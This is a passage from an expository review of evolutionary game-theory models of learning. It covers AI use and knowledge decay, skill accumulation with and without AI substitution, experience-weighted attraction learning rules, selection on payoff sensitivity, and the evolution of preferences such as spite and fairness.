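- **Updating the system.** Frequent updates brought little extra benefit beyond a certain point, but updating too rarely lowered the average, especially in a fast-changing world.
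- **Letting the system investigate.** An AI system that learned directly from the world raised the average substantially if its learning was cheap and usually successful. If it often reached wrong conclusions, it lowered the average unless people checked its answers.

The first two remedies use different information. Someone who decides in advance whether to ask knows only how reliable the system is on average, and at the stable mixture, asking and learning independently are equally good on average. Someone who checks an answer finds out whether that answer is wrong.

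In another simulation, each use of the AI system reduced a person's own chance of learning successfully by 10%. The average then fell below the level that people who checked answers had reached without this loss. When people could also learn from other people, at a higher price but without losing ability, they gradually used the AI system less and the average stayed high.

Le adds the next step in the loop, where people's writing trains the next AI model. People who found something out write what is true, and people who asked the model repeat its answer. At a stable mixture, the model's accuracy equals one minus the cost of finding out. If that cost is 0.3, the model is right 70% of the time, however it was built, because a more accurate model would lead more people to ask it instead of finding out for themselves. If 5% of facts change between model releases, about 12% of the training text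 must come from people who found things out to maintain that accuracy. If models generate 60% of the text, about 31% of people must keep learning independently.

Le also simulated people with different learning costs. When costs ranged evenly from 0 to 0.6 and models wrote 30% of the text, the average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model. People with the highest learning costs gained the most.

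Le tested one part of this account, the claim that copied knowledge goes out of date, on OPT-125m, a small language model. The training text gave the home cities of 2,000 fictional people. In the fastest-changing world, each person's city changed with probability 0.4 between generations, and 30% of each generation's text was fresh. The model named an outdated city for 8% of people if every generation started from the same original model, and for 21% if each generation continued training its predecessor. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3%. These results support the claim, but the experiment did not involve real people choosing whether to learn.

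The average payoff can even fall below its level without AI. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models pairs of people who share the benefit of a joint product. Each person works, uses AI or does nothing, and the replicator equation determines how common each choice becomes. Using AI takes less effort than working, but the quality of AI declines as more people use it, because models increasingly train on their own output.

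In one example from Baumann and colleagues, human work costs 2, using AI costs 1.5, and a product made entirely by humans gives each partner 4.5. Everyone works and earns 2.5 when AI is unavailable, but once it is available, half the population uses it and everyone earns 2.25. Workers and AI users gain equally from their own contributions, but both risk meeting a partner whose contribution is worth less. They prove that the average payoff always falls when the population settles at a mixture of human work and AI use. AI raises the average payoff for tasks that nobody would otherwise do.

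Copying does not always raise the average among AI agents either. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) finds that populations of language-model agents that control their own social learning do no better than independent learners using the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

### AI use and the skill of the group

In these models, people acquire correct answers. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) instead considers skills that can improve without limit, such as writing or design. It compares people who use no AI, people who use it as a complement (asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves), and people who use it as a substitute (having it do most of the work).

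The starting point is Joseph Henrich's 2004 model of how skills accumulate. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is z. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. The most likely result is z − α, where α is the typical shortfall, and the average is z − α + 0.577β, where β measures how widely results spread.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the shortfall and the spread, and that substitution reduces both more than complementary use does. A person's payoff in the replicator equation is their skill after learning. The table uses the settings from one of the paper's comparisons, with 1,000 people.

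| Use of AI | α | β | Average skill after learning, relative to z | Gain per generation if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 1.37 |

Everyone copies the same top person, so payoff differences are the same in every mixture. Substitution always earns the most, so the replicator equation leads to a population in which everyone uses it. Zhong and colleagues estimated the payoffs by simulating the learning step for many mixtures and reached the same conclusion. Other learning parameters changed the speed of selection but not the outcome.

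The last column follows from Henrich's formula for a population of N people who all learn in the same way. Average skill rises per generation by about

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The next generation copies the best of 1,000 results, which lies far above the average, so the spread β is multiplied by about 7.5, while the shortfall α counts only once. Substitution gives each person a better result than they would get alone, but it halves the spread that produces exceptional results for others to copy. In simulations that began with 10% of people using AI, the substitute population was ahead at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations.

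Whether AI speeds up progress also depends on population size. With these values of α and β and 1,000 people, it does so only if the percentage reduction in spread is less than about 27% of the percentage reduction in shortfall. Complementary use is just under this limit at 25%, because it reduces spread by 5% and shortfall by 20%. In a population of a million, the limit would be about 14%, and the same use of AI would slow progress.

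Rogers's imitators stop spreading because stale information harms them more than it harms independent learners. Nothing similar limits substitution, because the loss of exceptional results lowers the skill that everyone copies, including people who use no AI. The people who cause the loss are therefore at no disadvantage.

Zhong and colleagues therefore look at competition between groups. They divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one without AI, one in which 10% began as complement users and one in which 10% began as substitute users. People learned skills only within their group but sometimes copied a way of using AI from outsiders. When 85% of the encounters that could lead to such copying were within the group, complementary use spread to all three groups. Without group boundaries, substitution took over. In a larger set of runs with different settings, complementary use became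 dominant only when more than about 90% of these encounters were within the group.

The boundaries give a group of complement users time to build its skill advantage before substitution reaches it. The result depends on the model's settings, because Zhong and colleagues deliberately tested cases in which complementary use is better for the group in the long run. No one has measured AI's effect on the spread of skills over generations. Existing evidence comes mainly from single experiments and from observations that AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike. The model also assumes that generations of learning take equally long with and without AI. If AI made them much shorter, skills could reach a high level before the loss of variation slowed their growth.

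## Selection on the settings of a learning rule

Two agents can use the same learning rule and still learn differently, because they may inherit different settings for it, such as how fast old experience fades and how often the agent tries an action that looks worse. Selection can therefore act on these settings even when everyone learns by the same rule. In several models, selection does not favour the settings that make learning most accurate, mainly because the other agents are learning too.

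### A family of learning rules

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined many learning rules in one formula, which they called experience-weighted attraction. The agent has a motivation M(a) for each action a and a count n of its past experience. After each round,

M(a) ← [φnM(a) + w(a)π(a)]/(ρn + 1),

and the count n becomes ρn + 1. Here π(a) is the payoff that action a earns, or would have earned, against the partner's move. The weight w(a) is 1 for the action the agent took and δ for every other action. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λM(a)), which is the softmax rule of Q-learning with λ in place of 1/τ.

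The rule has four settings. Memory, φ, determines how much of the old motivation the agent keeps. ρ determines how fast the count grows, and a large count makes each new round matter less. δ is the weight on forgone payoffs, those of actions the agent did not take. Sensitivity, λ, determines how closely choices follow motivations, so a low λ means more exploration. Particular values of these settings give rules that researchers had studied separately.

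| Learning rule | φ | ρ | δ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear operator | between 0 and 1 | equal to φ | 0 | Averages what each action has earned recently |
| Relative payoff sum | up to 1 | 0 | 0 | Adds up what each action has earned and chooses in proportion to the totals |
| Cournot adjustment | 0 | 0 | 1 | Plays the best reply to the partner's last move (λ is infinite) |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 | Averages what each action would have earned against all past moves |

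The weight on forgone payoffs, δ, can determine whether a round makes an agent more or less likely to repeat its action. Suppose an agent in the hawk-dove game has a motivation of 1 for both actions, with φ, ρ, λ and n all equal to 1. It plays Dove against a Dove and earns 2, where Hawk would have earned 3. If δ = 0, its motivations become 1.5 for Dove and 0.5 for Hawk, and its probability of playing Hawk falls from 50% to 27%. If δ = 1, the motivation for Hawk becomes 2 and the probability rises to 62%.

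Since actions are random, motivations follow a jagged path that is hard to analyse. Dridi and Lehmann replace it with differential equations. They set ρ to 1, so that the count grows by one each round and the learning steps shrink. They then average each step over everyone's random choices, and convert motivations into probabilities with the softmax rule. If pₐ is the probability of action a and uₐ its average payoff, the result is

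pₐ′ = pₐ{λ[Rₐ − Σₖ pₖRₖ] − ε[ln pₐ − Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ]}, with Rₐ = [pₐ + δ(1 − pₐ)]uₐ.

The number ε depends on memory. It is 1 when φ = 1, and 0 when φ is above 1 by the small amount that exactly offsets the growing count. Like the equation for Q-learning, this one has a replicator part and an exploration part that acts like mutation. The new quantity is R, the average reinforcement of an action. When δ = 1, R equals the average payoff, as in the ordinary replicator equation. When δ = 0, it equals pₐuₐ, so an action gains from being taken often as well as from having a high payoff.

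The method also covers games that change at random from round to round. Agents that cannot tell which game they are playing learn as if they were playing a single game with the average payoffs.

Stochastic approximation theory guarantees that the equations match the learning process only in the long run. Dridi and Lehmann therefore simulated pairs of hawk-dove players for 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. The equations usually predicted the outcome well, but they failed in three situations. When λ was very small, choices stayed almost random. When the players started without a preference, chance decided which equilibrium they reached. When λ was very large, players could get stuck with a bad initial preference. In one simulation with λ = 1,000, both players began with a strong preference for Hawk, and one of them switched to Dove only after about 2,000 rounds.

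### Exploring less does not always pay

A higher λ makes an agent rely more on what it has learned, which helps only if it has learned the right thing. Dridi and Lehmann show this with a foraging model in which one kind of patch is worth slightly more than another, for instance 5.3 against 5. Scroungers don't learn, but follow learners and take half of what they find. Two types of learner compete, both with ε = 1. Fictitious players take forgone payoffs fully into account (δ = 1), and reinforcement learners ignore them (δ = 0).

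If s is the share of scroungers, a fictitious player ends up visiting the better patch with probability

1/[1 + exp(−λ(1 − s/2)(V₁ − V₂))],

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the patches. Scroungers settle at 38% of the population whichever learner wins. With the values above, a fictitious player therefore picks the better patch 56% of the time at λ = 1 and 92% of the time at λ = 10.

Reinforcement learners respond to λ in a more complicated way. When λ is low, they end up visiting the better patch a little more than half the time, and a slightly higher λ helps. Beyond a critical value, a second stable state appears, in which the learner mostly visits the worse patch. When λ is very high, the learner settles on one patch for life. It settles on the better one if its initial probability of going there was above V₂/(V₁ + V₂), and on the worse one otherwise. If initial probabilities are spread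 evenly between 0 and 1, a share V₁/(V₁ + V₂) of the learners, here 51%, settle on the better patch.

Selection keeps whichever learner visits the better patch more often. A fictitious player with λ = 1 therefore displaces a reinforcement learner with λ = 1,000, even though the fictitious player's choices are far noisier. Any λ above 0.24 is enough for the fictitious player to win. The reinforcement learner does worse because each visit to a patch strengthens its habit of going there, while its motivation to visit the neglected patch fades. The best amount of exploration thus depends on the rule's other settings, so selection on λ cannot be studied separately from them. The learners in this model don't influence one another, so the result doesn't come from strategic interaction.

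### Learning from payoffs received or imagined

Using forgone payoffs helped the foragers, and it seems like a general advantage because the agent uses more information. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, tested this in two-player games. Trial-and-error learners (δ = 0) competed with learners that also reinforce untaken actions according to the imagined payoffs (δ = 1). The imagined payoffs were always correct, because the agents could work them out or see what others earned. The game changed from round to round, and the average game was a prisoner's dilemma, hawk-dove or a coordination game in which two players earn 5 if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise.

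In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 3 and gives the partner 5. Imaginative learners come to defect, because after cooperating they always see that defecting would have earned 3 more. Trial-and-error learners don't make this comparison. When two of them cooperate, each earns 2, which reinforces cooperation, so they can learn to cooperate. A trial-and-error learner paired with an imaginative one earns −3 by cooperating and soon learns to defect. Over a long lifetime with one partner, two trial-and-error learners who cooperate therefore average 2 each per round, while every other pairing averages 0. Trial-and-error learners take over, even if imagining payoffs costs nothing.

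The next table gives the percentage of trial-and-error learners after selection in simulations with 500 rounds per lifetime and λ = 10. In each cell, the first number is for learners without the exploration term (ε = 0), and the second is for learners with it (ε = 1).

| Average game | Initial preferences | One partner for life | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | All prefer cooperating | 99 / 98 | 20 / 5 |
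| Prisoner's dilemma | All prefer defecting | 98 / 50 | 48 / 4 |
| Hawk-dove | Trial-and-error learners prefer Hawk, the others Dove | 97 / 98 | 18 / 11 |
| Hawk-dove | Trial-and-error learners prefer Dove, the others Hawk | 1 / 1 | 7 / 5 |
| Coordination | All prefer the same side | 27 / 56 | 1 / 6 |

The 50 in the second row is an average of two outcomes. Whichever rule the population started with kept the other one out.

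In hawk-dove with lasting partners, the learning rule hardly matters. The type that starts out more inclined to play Hawk teaches the other type to play Dove and so wins. With a new partner every round, imaginative learners dominate nearly everywhere because they learn the best reply to the population, which selection favors in this setting. Jens Josephson reached a similar conclusion in 2008 for agents with random partners.

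In the prisoner's dilemma, trial-and-error learners are no longer stable when λ is low, because they take too long to stop cooperating with defectors. A short lifetime makes this worse. Their advantage also depends on exploitation giving a negative reward. Adding 4 to every payoff leaves the game and the replicator equation for types unchanged, but cooperating with a defector would then earn 1 instead of −3. According to the learning equation, a trial-and-error learner that cooperates more than 80% of the time would then learn to cooperate with a defector forever, because each round of cooperation would reinforce the habit.

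### Does a stable rule learn the stable strategy?

In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that an evolutionarily stable learning rule must learn the evolutionarily stable strategy of the game. In hawk-dove, for example, it would have to lead agents to play Hawk half the time. The relative payoff sum goes back to Harley's work. In *Finding the evolutionarily stable learning rule for frequency-dependent foraging*, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2009) had it compete with the linear operator and a rule that forgets nothing. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by simulated mutation and selection, tuned the settings of all three rules in a producer–scrounger game with a changing environment. The relative payoff sum was stable, with settings under which the tendency to produce almost never died out and the tendency to scrounge responded strongly to recent rewards.

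McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) object in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* that Harley treats the behaviour of others as a fixed environment for the agent to learn about. In a small group that stays together, an agent's behaviour also changes what the others learn, and the agent can benefit from that.

Their example has five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each earns the number of other players who chose the opposite action. Without learning, there is only one equilibrium in which everyone has the same strategy. Each player chooses each action half the time and earns 2 on average. A newcomer with any other strategy also averages 2, because on average two of the other four players choose each action.

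Now suppose that four players learn, and the fifth always chooses action 2. Let p be the probability with which the learners choose action 2. A learner that picks action 1 earns 3p from the other learners and 1 from the committed player. A learner that picks action 2 earns 3(1 − p). Learners adjust until both actions pay the same:

3p + 1 = 3(1 − p), so p = 1/3.

Each learner then chooses action 1 two thirds of the time, and the committed player earns 4 × 2/3 = 8/3. The learners still earn 2, as they would without the committed player. A rare committed type therefore earns more than the learners around it and invades. It can exploit the learners because they have learned a best reply to the group.

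The same calculation works for a newcomer that chooses action 2 with any fixed probability q. Its payoff is

2 + (8/3)(q − 1/2)².

A newcomer among learners earns the least by playing each action half the time, which is the strategy Harley's argument recommends. It earns more the more consistently it plays one action, whichever action that is. This calculation assumes that the learners have finished adjusting, but McNamara and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated learning in groups of ten.

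Players committed to action 2 earn less when there are more of them. If two of the five players always choose action 2, the three learners all move to action 1, and the committed players earn 3 each while the learners earn 2 each. If three players are committed, they earn 2 each and the two learners earn 3 each. If all five are committed, they all earn nothing.

### How biases evolve

An agent can learn with a bias instead of giving up learning. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* simulates 15,000 agents in small groups. Each agent learns from rewards that may differ from its real payoffs. In hawk-dove, the bias multiplies the value of the prize but not the cost of injury. An agent that overvalues the prize plays Hawk more often. Others in its group then do worse with Hawk, learn to play Dove, and leave more prizes to the biased agent.

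Selection therefore favours agents that overvalue the prize, until everyone does. By then most agents earn slightly more when they play Dove than when they play Hawk. They still wouldn't gain by playing Dove more often, because the others would learn to play Hawk more. The population's average payoff falls as the bias spreads. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* reports the same result in a producer–scrounger game and in a game where agents choose between foraging alone and sharing a common resource. The bias is large in small groups and almost disappears in groups of 50, where one agent has little influence on what the others learn. A biased learner doesn't pursue its real payoff, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* examines learners that depart from selfishness more explicitly.

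In that model, sexual reproduction gives offspring a bias close to the average of their parents' biases, which keeps the population in a single cluster. McNamara and colleagues ask whether selection would otherwise split it. They use two kinds of bias. In one, agents keep a separate estimate of what each action pays and overvalue the rewards of one action. In the other, agents start life with a preference for one action and then learn without distortion. Agents play one of three games in groups of ten:

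- In a symmetric foraging game, each agent chooses one of two equally good patches and gets less food the more others choose the same one.
- In a producer–scrounger game, a producer that finds food eats 2 units and shares another 3 equally with all the scroungers.
- In hawk-dove, two random members of the group fight over a prize worth 2, and an injury costs 4.

In each game, selection moves the average bias towards a particular value. In the symmetric game this value is zero, because neither patch is better. In the producer–scrounger game, agents evolve either to value food about 11% more if they scrounged it, or to begin life with a strong preference for scrounging.

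Once the population has reached this value, agents with a different bias do better than everyone else. As in the five-player example, this is because an agent that leans further towards either action is more consistent and pushes the others towards the opposite action. A more extreme agent also teaches the others faster, which helps when lifetimes are short. Selection therefore first moves the population to this value and then favours agents with a bias on either side of it, which is the condition for evolutionary branching.

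McNamara and colleagues simulated 50,000 generations of the producer–scrounger game with asexual reproduction. When the bias affected rewards, the population split into three types. One overvalued scrounged food, another overvalued food it found itself, and a third was nearly unbiased and learned whichever tactic its group lacked. When the bias affected only the initial preference, the population split into two types, one that started out scrounging and one that was flexible. Flexible agents persist because an extreme agent risks ending up in a group with others like itself.

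The pressure to split was very weak in hawk-dove, and in all three games it should weaken as groups grow. McNamara and colleagues could not find a general theory of when this pressure is strong.

Learning can also divide a population by physical ability. Without learning, selection in hawk-dove led to a single best level of fighting ability. When agents learned, poor fighters could invade, because fighting ability has disadvantages outside the game and poor fighters quickly learned not to play Hawk. Their advantage was much larger if they also began life with a preference for Dove. The simulated population ended up with a distinct group of very poor fighters. Behavioural differences within a group of animals can thus be partly inherited and partly learned, and learning helps maintain the inherited differences.

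### Payoff sensitivity

The most thorough study of a single setting is by Couto and colleagues, who ask how sensitive to payoffs a learner should be. Two agents play the same game many times. At each step, a random one of them compares its payoff π with the payoff π′ that its other strategy would have earned against the partner's current strategy. It switches with probability

1/[1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))].

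At β = 0 the agent switches with probability one half. When β is very large, it switches if and only if that would raise its payoff. Biologists call β the strength of selection when they use this formula for imitation or evolution, but here it is an inherited trait of each learner. Couto and colleagues calculate the average payoffs of every pair of learners over a long lifetime, then use invasion fitness (the payoff advantage of a rare newcomer over the residents) to determine whether β rises or falls.

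They scale payoffs so that two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A lone cooperator earns −B, and a lone defector earns 1 − A. If both players have the same β, the fraction of time they spend in each combination is

- exp(Aβ)/S for mutual cooperation,
- exp(Bβ)/S for mutual defection, and
- 1/S for each combination in which only one cooperates,

where S = 2 + exp(Aβ) + exp(Bβ). At β = 0 all four combinations are equally common.

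**Prisoner's dilemma.** Dividing the payoffs of the first section's prisoner's dilemma by ten gives a game of this form, with A = −0.5 and B = 0.5. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, so a learner cooperates with probability 1/[1 + exp(β/2)], whatever its partner does. This probability is 27% at β = 2 and 8% at β = 5. A more sensitive learner cooperates less often, so it earns more than a less sensitive one against any partner. Selection therefore raises sensitivity without limit, which lowers the population's average payoff. Two learners with β = 2 earn 0.27 each, while two with β = 5 earn only 0.08 each.

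A finite β can be best, however, when the gain from defecting against a cooperator is much smaller than the gain from defecting against a defector. If these gains are 0.05 and 1, a learner with β = 5 that reconsiders its strategy chooses cooperation 44% of the time when its partner is cooperating, but less than 1% of the time when its partner is defecting. An agent that cooperates now and then can therefore get its partner to cooperate too.

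**Snowdrift game.** In the example from Couto and colleagues, a lone defector earns 1.5 and a lone cooperator 0.1. The game has two equilibria, in each of which one player cooperates and the other defects. Two learners with the same sensitivity β spend 63% of the time in one of these equilibria if β = 2, and 91% if β = 16. The formulas give the following average payoffs when learners of both kinds meet.

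| | Against β = 2 | Against β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| β = 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

Each type does best when it differs from its partner, so each can invade a population of the other, as Hawks and Doves can. If these were the only types, the replicator equation would lead to a population with about 45% noisy learners.

In a mixed pair, the noisy learner earns more than its accurate partner, 0.735 against 0.628. When the noisy learner cooperates and its partner defects, the noisy learner earns 0.1 and its partner earns 1.5. Switching to defection would lower the noisy learner's payoff by only 0.1, so it makes this mistake 45% of the times it reconsiders. Both players then earn nothing. If the accurate learner reconsiders next, it switches to cooperation with probability 83%, which raises the noisy learner's payoff to 1.5. Switching back to cooperation would now lower the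 noisy learner's payoff by 0.5, so it makes that mistake only 27% of the times it reconsiders. The noisy learner's errors therefore tend to move the pair from the equilibrium in which it earns 0.1 to the one in which it earns 1.5.

Couto and colleagues let β evolve from zero in a population of 10,000 agents. It rose at first, because noisier agents wasted more time outside the two equilibria, and then stopped near 5.58, where neither a noisier nor a more accurate learner can invade. They assume that accurate learning takes no extra mental effort, so saving effort does not explain the remaining noise.

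This mechanism requires that an agent loses more by leaving the better-paid role than by leaving the other. In the notation above, Couto and colleagues derive the conditions as B > A if the defector has the better role and B < A − 1 if the cooperator has it. The hawk-dove game of the first section lies on the boundary, because a Hawk facing a Dove loses 1 point by switching, and so does a Dove facing a Hawk. Noise then moves a pair in both directions equally often and only wastes time, so sensitivity would rise without limit.

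**Stag hunt.** When hunting hare is the safer choice (B > A), accurate learners settle on it, though hunting stag together would give both a higher payoff. Rescaling the first section's stag hunt payoffs gives A = 1 and B = 3. Two learners with β = 1 then hunt stag together 11% of the time, and two with β = 2 do so less than 2%. A noisy learner sometimes hunts stag without good reason, and an accurate partner responds by joining in. The pair therefore hunts stag together more often, and the accurate partner's quick responses limit how long either hunts stag alone.

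In the stag hunt that Couto and colleagues simulate, the learners' sensitivity, β, rises to about 3.01, where both noisier and more accurate learners can invade. The population then splits into a group that chooses almost at random and a group that nearly always plays the best reply. Average payoffs fall at first but eventually rise, and the split benefits both individuals and the population. If hunting stag is the safer choice, accurate learners already reach the best outcome, and β rises without limit.

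Noise can persist even in games where cooperating is always best for both players. For a small range of such payoffs, a population that starts with low sensitivity settles at a finite sensitivity, while one that starts with high sensitivity keeps becoming more accurate. Two learners would do better if both were accurate, but a single learner may gain by being noisier because its accurate partner then cooperates even more often.

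### Other rules and larger groups

Couto and colleagues repeated the analysis, with λ as the evolving trait, for four rules from the experience-weighted attraction family: stochastic fictitious play, a rule that fully uses forgone payoffs without the exploration part, and two kinds of reinforcement learning. For each rule, they found games in which sensitivity settles at a finite value, most often games with more than one equilibrium, such as the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. However, the rules differed greatly in which settings could invade which, so the numbers 5.58 and 3.01 apply only to the original switching rule and payoffs. It seems to be general that selection can favor some noise, but the amount it favors has to be worked out for each rule.

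Larger groups should weaken the effect, because one erratic agent changes its partners' situation less. Couto and colleagues still found all three outcomes (unlimited growth in sensitivity, a stable finite value, and a split) among three players sharing a public good, depending on how the benefit grows with the number of contributors. But three is a small group, and reward biases nearly disappear in groups of 50, which suggests that these strategic advantages matter mainly for agents that meet few others.

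Repeated games give the same three outcomes. When two learners choose between always defecting and Tit For Tat, the outcome for sensitivity depends on how much they value future rounds.

These results also depend on the separation of timescales. In earlier simulations by György Szabó, Jeromos Vukov and Attila Szolnoki, agents on a grid changed their strategies and their noise levels at the same rate, so lasting differences between accurate and noisy learners could not arise. Without those differences, a noisy learner could not gain an advantage by shaping how an accurate one behaves. Couto and colleagues compare that advantage to the Red King effect in biology, in which the more slowly evolving of two cooperating species can get the larger share of the benefits.

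## Selection on what learners aim for

An agent can earn more by aiming for something other than its own payoff, because its aim changes how others treat it. The biased learners of the previous section gained this way by overvaluing a prize. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered a general method for studying such cases, the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent inherits preferences, which rank the possible outcomes, and acts on them. Its payoff in the game, such as offspring or money, then determines how fast its type spreads. Selection therefore acts on preferences only through the behaviour they produce.

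Güth and Yaari used the method to explain why people punish cheaters at a cost to themselves. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied it to retaliation. A victim gains nothing by retaliating, because the damage is done. But if others know that an agent wants to retaliate, they have a reason not to harm it, so agents with this desire can be more successful than agents without it.

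### Fishing in a shared lake

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example with numbers. Two people fish in the same lake. If one makes an effort of x and the other an effort of y, the first earns

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x².

The other person's effort lowers the return because it leaves fewer fish. Someone who wants to maximise their own payoff responds to an effort of y with an effort of 5 − y/4, so two such people both settle on an effort of 4 and earn 16 each.

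A spiteful type instead maximises its own payoff minus half of its partner's. It replies to an effort of y with 5 − y/8, which is always more than a payoff-maximiser would choose. If a spiteful agent and a payoff-maximiser know each other's preferences, the spiteful agent settles on an effort of 4.52 and the payoff-maximiser on 3.87.

| | Against a payoff-maximiser | Against a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
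| Payoff-maximiser | 16.00 | 14.98 |
| Spiteful agent | 16.02 | 14.81 |

A rare spiteful agent earns slightly more than the payoff-maximisers around it, so it invades. It fishes more than would maximise its own payoff if its partner's catch stayed fixed. This lowers its payoff a little, but its partner responds by fishing less, which more than makes up for the loss. Two spiteful agents do badly together, so the replicator equation leads to a mixture with about 13% spiteful agents.

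Milder spite can take over completely. Suppose everyone adds −0.2 times the partner's payoff to their own. They reply to an effort of y with 5 − 0.2y, so a newcomer who settles on an effort of y earns 7.5y − 0.9y². This is highest at y = 4.17, the effort residents make with each other. A more spiteful or less spiteful newcomer therefore earns less than the residents do. Everyone now earns 15.6 instead of 16.

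If each person's effort helps the other, selection favours altruism. With a payoff of (10 + y/2)x − x², the same calculation gives a stable weight of +1/3 on the partner's payoff. Altruists work harder, which encourages their partners to work harder too, and the average payoff rises from 44.4 to 46.9.

According to Alger, Aviad Heifetz and colleagues proved that types with other preferences can invade a population of payoff-maximisers in a broad class of games with smoothly varying payoffs.

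### Whether others can see an agent's preferences

The payoff-maximiser in the lake fishes less because it knows that its partner is spiteful. If it could not tell which partners were spiteful, it would choose an effort of 4 with everyone. A rare spiteful agent would reply with 4.5 and earn 15.75, less than the 16 that everyone else earns, so spite would die out.

The same contrast appears in much more general models. *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) models agents that learn strategies according to their preferences while selection slowly changes those preferences. Only efficient outcomes, those with the highest joint payoff, can be stable when agents know each other's preferences, and only Nash equilibria of the payoff game can be stable when they do not.

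Suppose that everyone in a stag hunt hunts hare and earns 3. Newcomers who can recognise one another hunt hare when they meet residents, still earning 3, but hunt stag when they meet each other, earning 4. They spread, so hunting hare is not stable. Newcomers who cannot recognise one another have to treat everyone alike. If they are rare and hunt stag, they nearly always meet a hare hunter and earn nothing.

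Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that occasional recognition can be enough to give newcomers an advantage. Newcomers who recognise each other in only 1% of their meetings still earn 3 with residents, and they average 3.01 with each other. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that this result requires a signal that fully reveals the partner's preferences when it arrives. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who switches earns less) is stable, however often agents receive the signal. In the stag hunt, a newcomer who hunts stag loses 3 if the partner is a resident and gains only 1 if the partner is a fellow newcomer. A newcomer should therefore hunt stag only if at least three quarters of the partners who look like fellow newcomers really are. When newcomers are rare, a weak signal cannot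 identify them that reliably.

Some proposed explanations of fairness are similarly fragile. *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) studies two players who bid in turn for shares of a prize of uncertain size. If the bids together exceed the prize, neither player gets anything. Players who care only about their own payoff bid too much, while players who dislike inequality bid less and reach agreement more often. Fairness therefore spreads, but even slight uncertainty about the other player's type overturns this result.

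Agents may also fake their preferences. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes the danger from mimics, who benefit by signaling a preference for cooperation and then defecting. In its model, the abilities to detect and conceal preferences evolve together with the preferences themselves, rather than being fixed in advance.

Unselfish preferences can spread without recognition if agents tend to meet their own type. Suppose that agents in the first section's donation game (benefit 15, cost 5) meet their own type with probability r and a random partner otherwise. Cooperators earn 15r − 5 more than defectors, so cooperation spreads when r is above one third. An agent makes the choice that selection favors if it gives weight r to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, and weight 1 − r to its actual payoff. Economists call a type with such preferences *Homo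 moralis*.

Agents may also choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), preferences determine which pairings and behaviour are stable, and the payoffs each type earns in these pairings determine which preferences spread.

### How fast behaviour adjusts

Most of these models compare stable states, but Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, models how a population moves between them. Players in his model quickly learn to act on their preferences, while selection slowly changes those preferences. They don't know each other's preferences and respond only to how common each action is.

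Preferences take the form of biases. In hawk-dove, an agent with a bias of 0.5 acts as if Hawk's payoff were half a point higher than it is. If a share x of the population plays Hawk, Dove's payoff is 2x − 1 higher than Hawk's, so agents play Hawk if their bias is at least that large. Suppose biases are spread evenly from −2.6 to 1.4. Then the 40% of the population with biases above −0.2 play Hawk, and they earn 0.2 more than the Doves.

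Selection increases the share of every bias above −0.2. But as Hawks become more common, Hawk pays less, and agents whose bias is only just above −0.2 switch to Dove. Behaviour therefore changes more slowly than it would among agents with fixed strategies. In general,

x′ = (rate of change with fixed strategies)/(1 − Lf),

where f is the density of agents who are on the verge of switching, and L measures how much an action's advantage grows as the action becomes more common. In this example L is −2 and f is 1/4, so the denominator is 1.5 and the share of Hawks rises at two thirds of the usual speed. The population approaches half Hawks and half Doves. In the end, agents play Hawk if they are biased towards it at all, and no bias disappears.

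In the stag hunt L is +4, so learning speeds up the change. When stag hunters become rarer, the payoff from hunting stag falls, and agents who were almost indifferent switch to hare. If f reaches 1/4, the denominator is zero and behaviour jumps. At that density, each 0.1-point interval of bias near the threshold contains 2.5% of the population. If the agents in one interval switch, the payoff from hunting stag falls by another 0.1 points, which makes the next 2.5% switch, and so on. A large part of the population can therefore change its behaviour at once, although its preferences have hardly changed.

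Sandholm also considers a limit on how fast behaviour can change. The jump then becomes a short period of rapid change, which gets shorter as the limit rises. He connects these jumps to Timur Kuran's work on the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the Eastern European revolutions of 1989. Kuran explained the suddenness of these revolutions by small shifts in preferences that came from outside his model, whereas in Sandholm's model the population's own behaviour can cause such shifts.

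The biases affect how the population evolves more than where it ends up. In hawk-dove, the population still ends up at half Hawks. In the stag hunt, everyone ends up hunting stag if more than three quarters of the population did so initially, and hare if fewer did. This agrees with Possajennikov's result for agents who cannot see each other's preferences.

### A learner that aims for joint payoff and fairness

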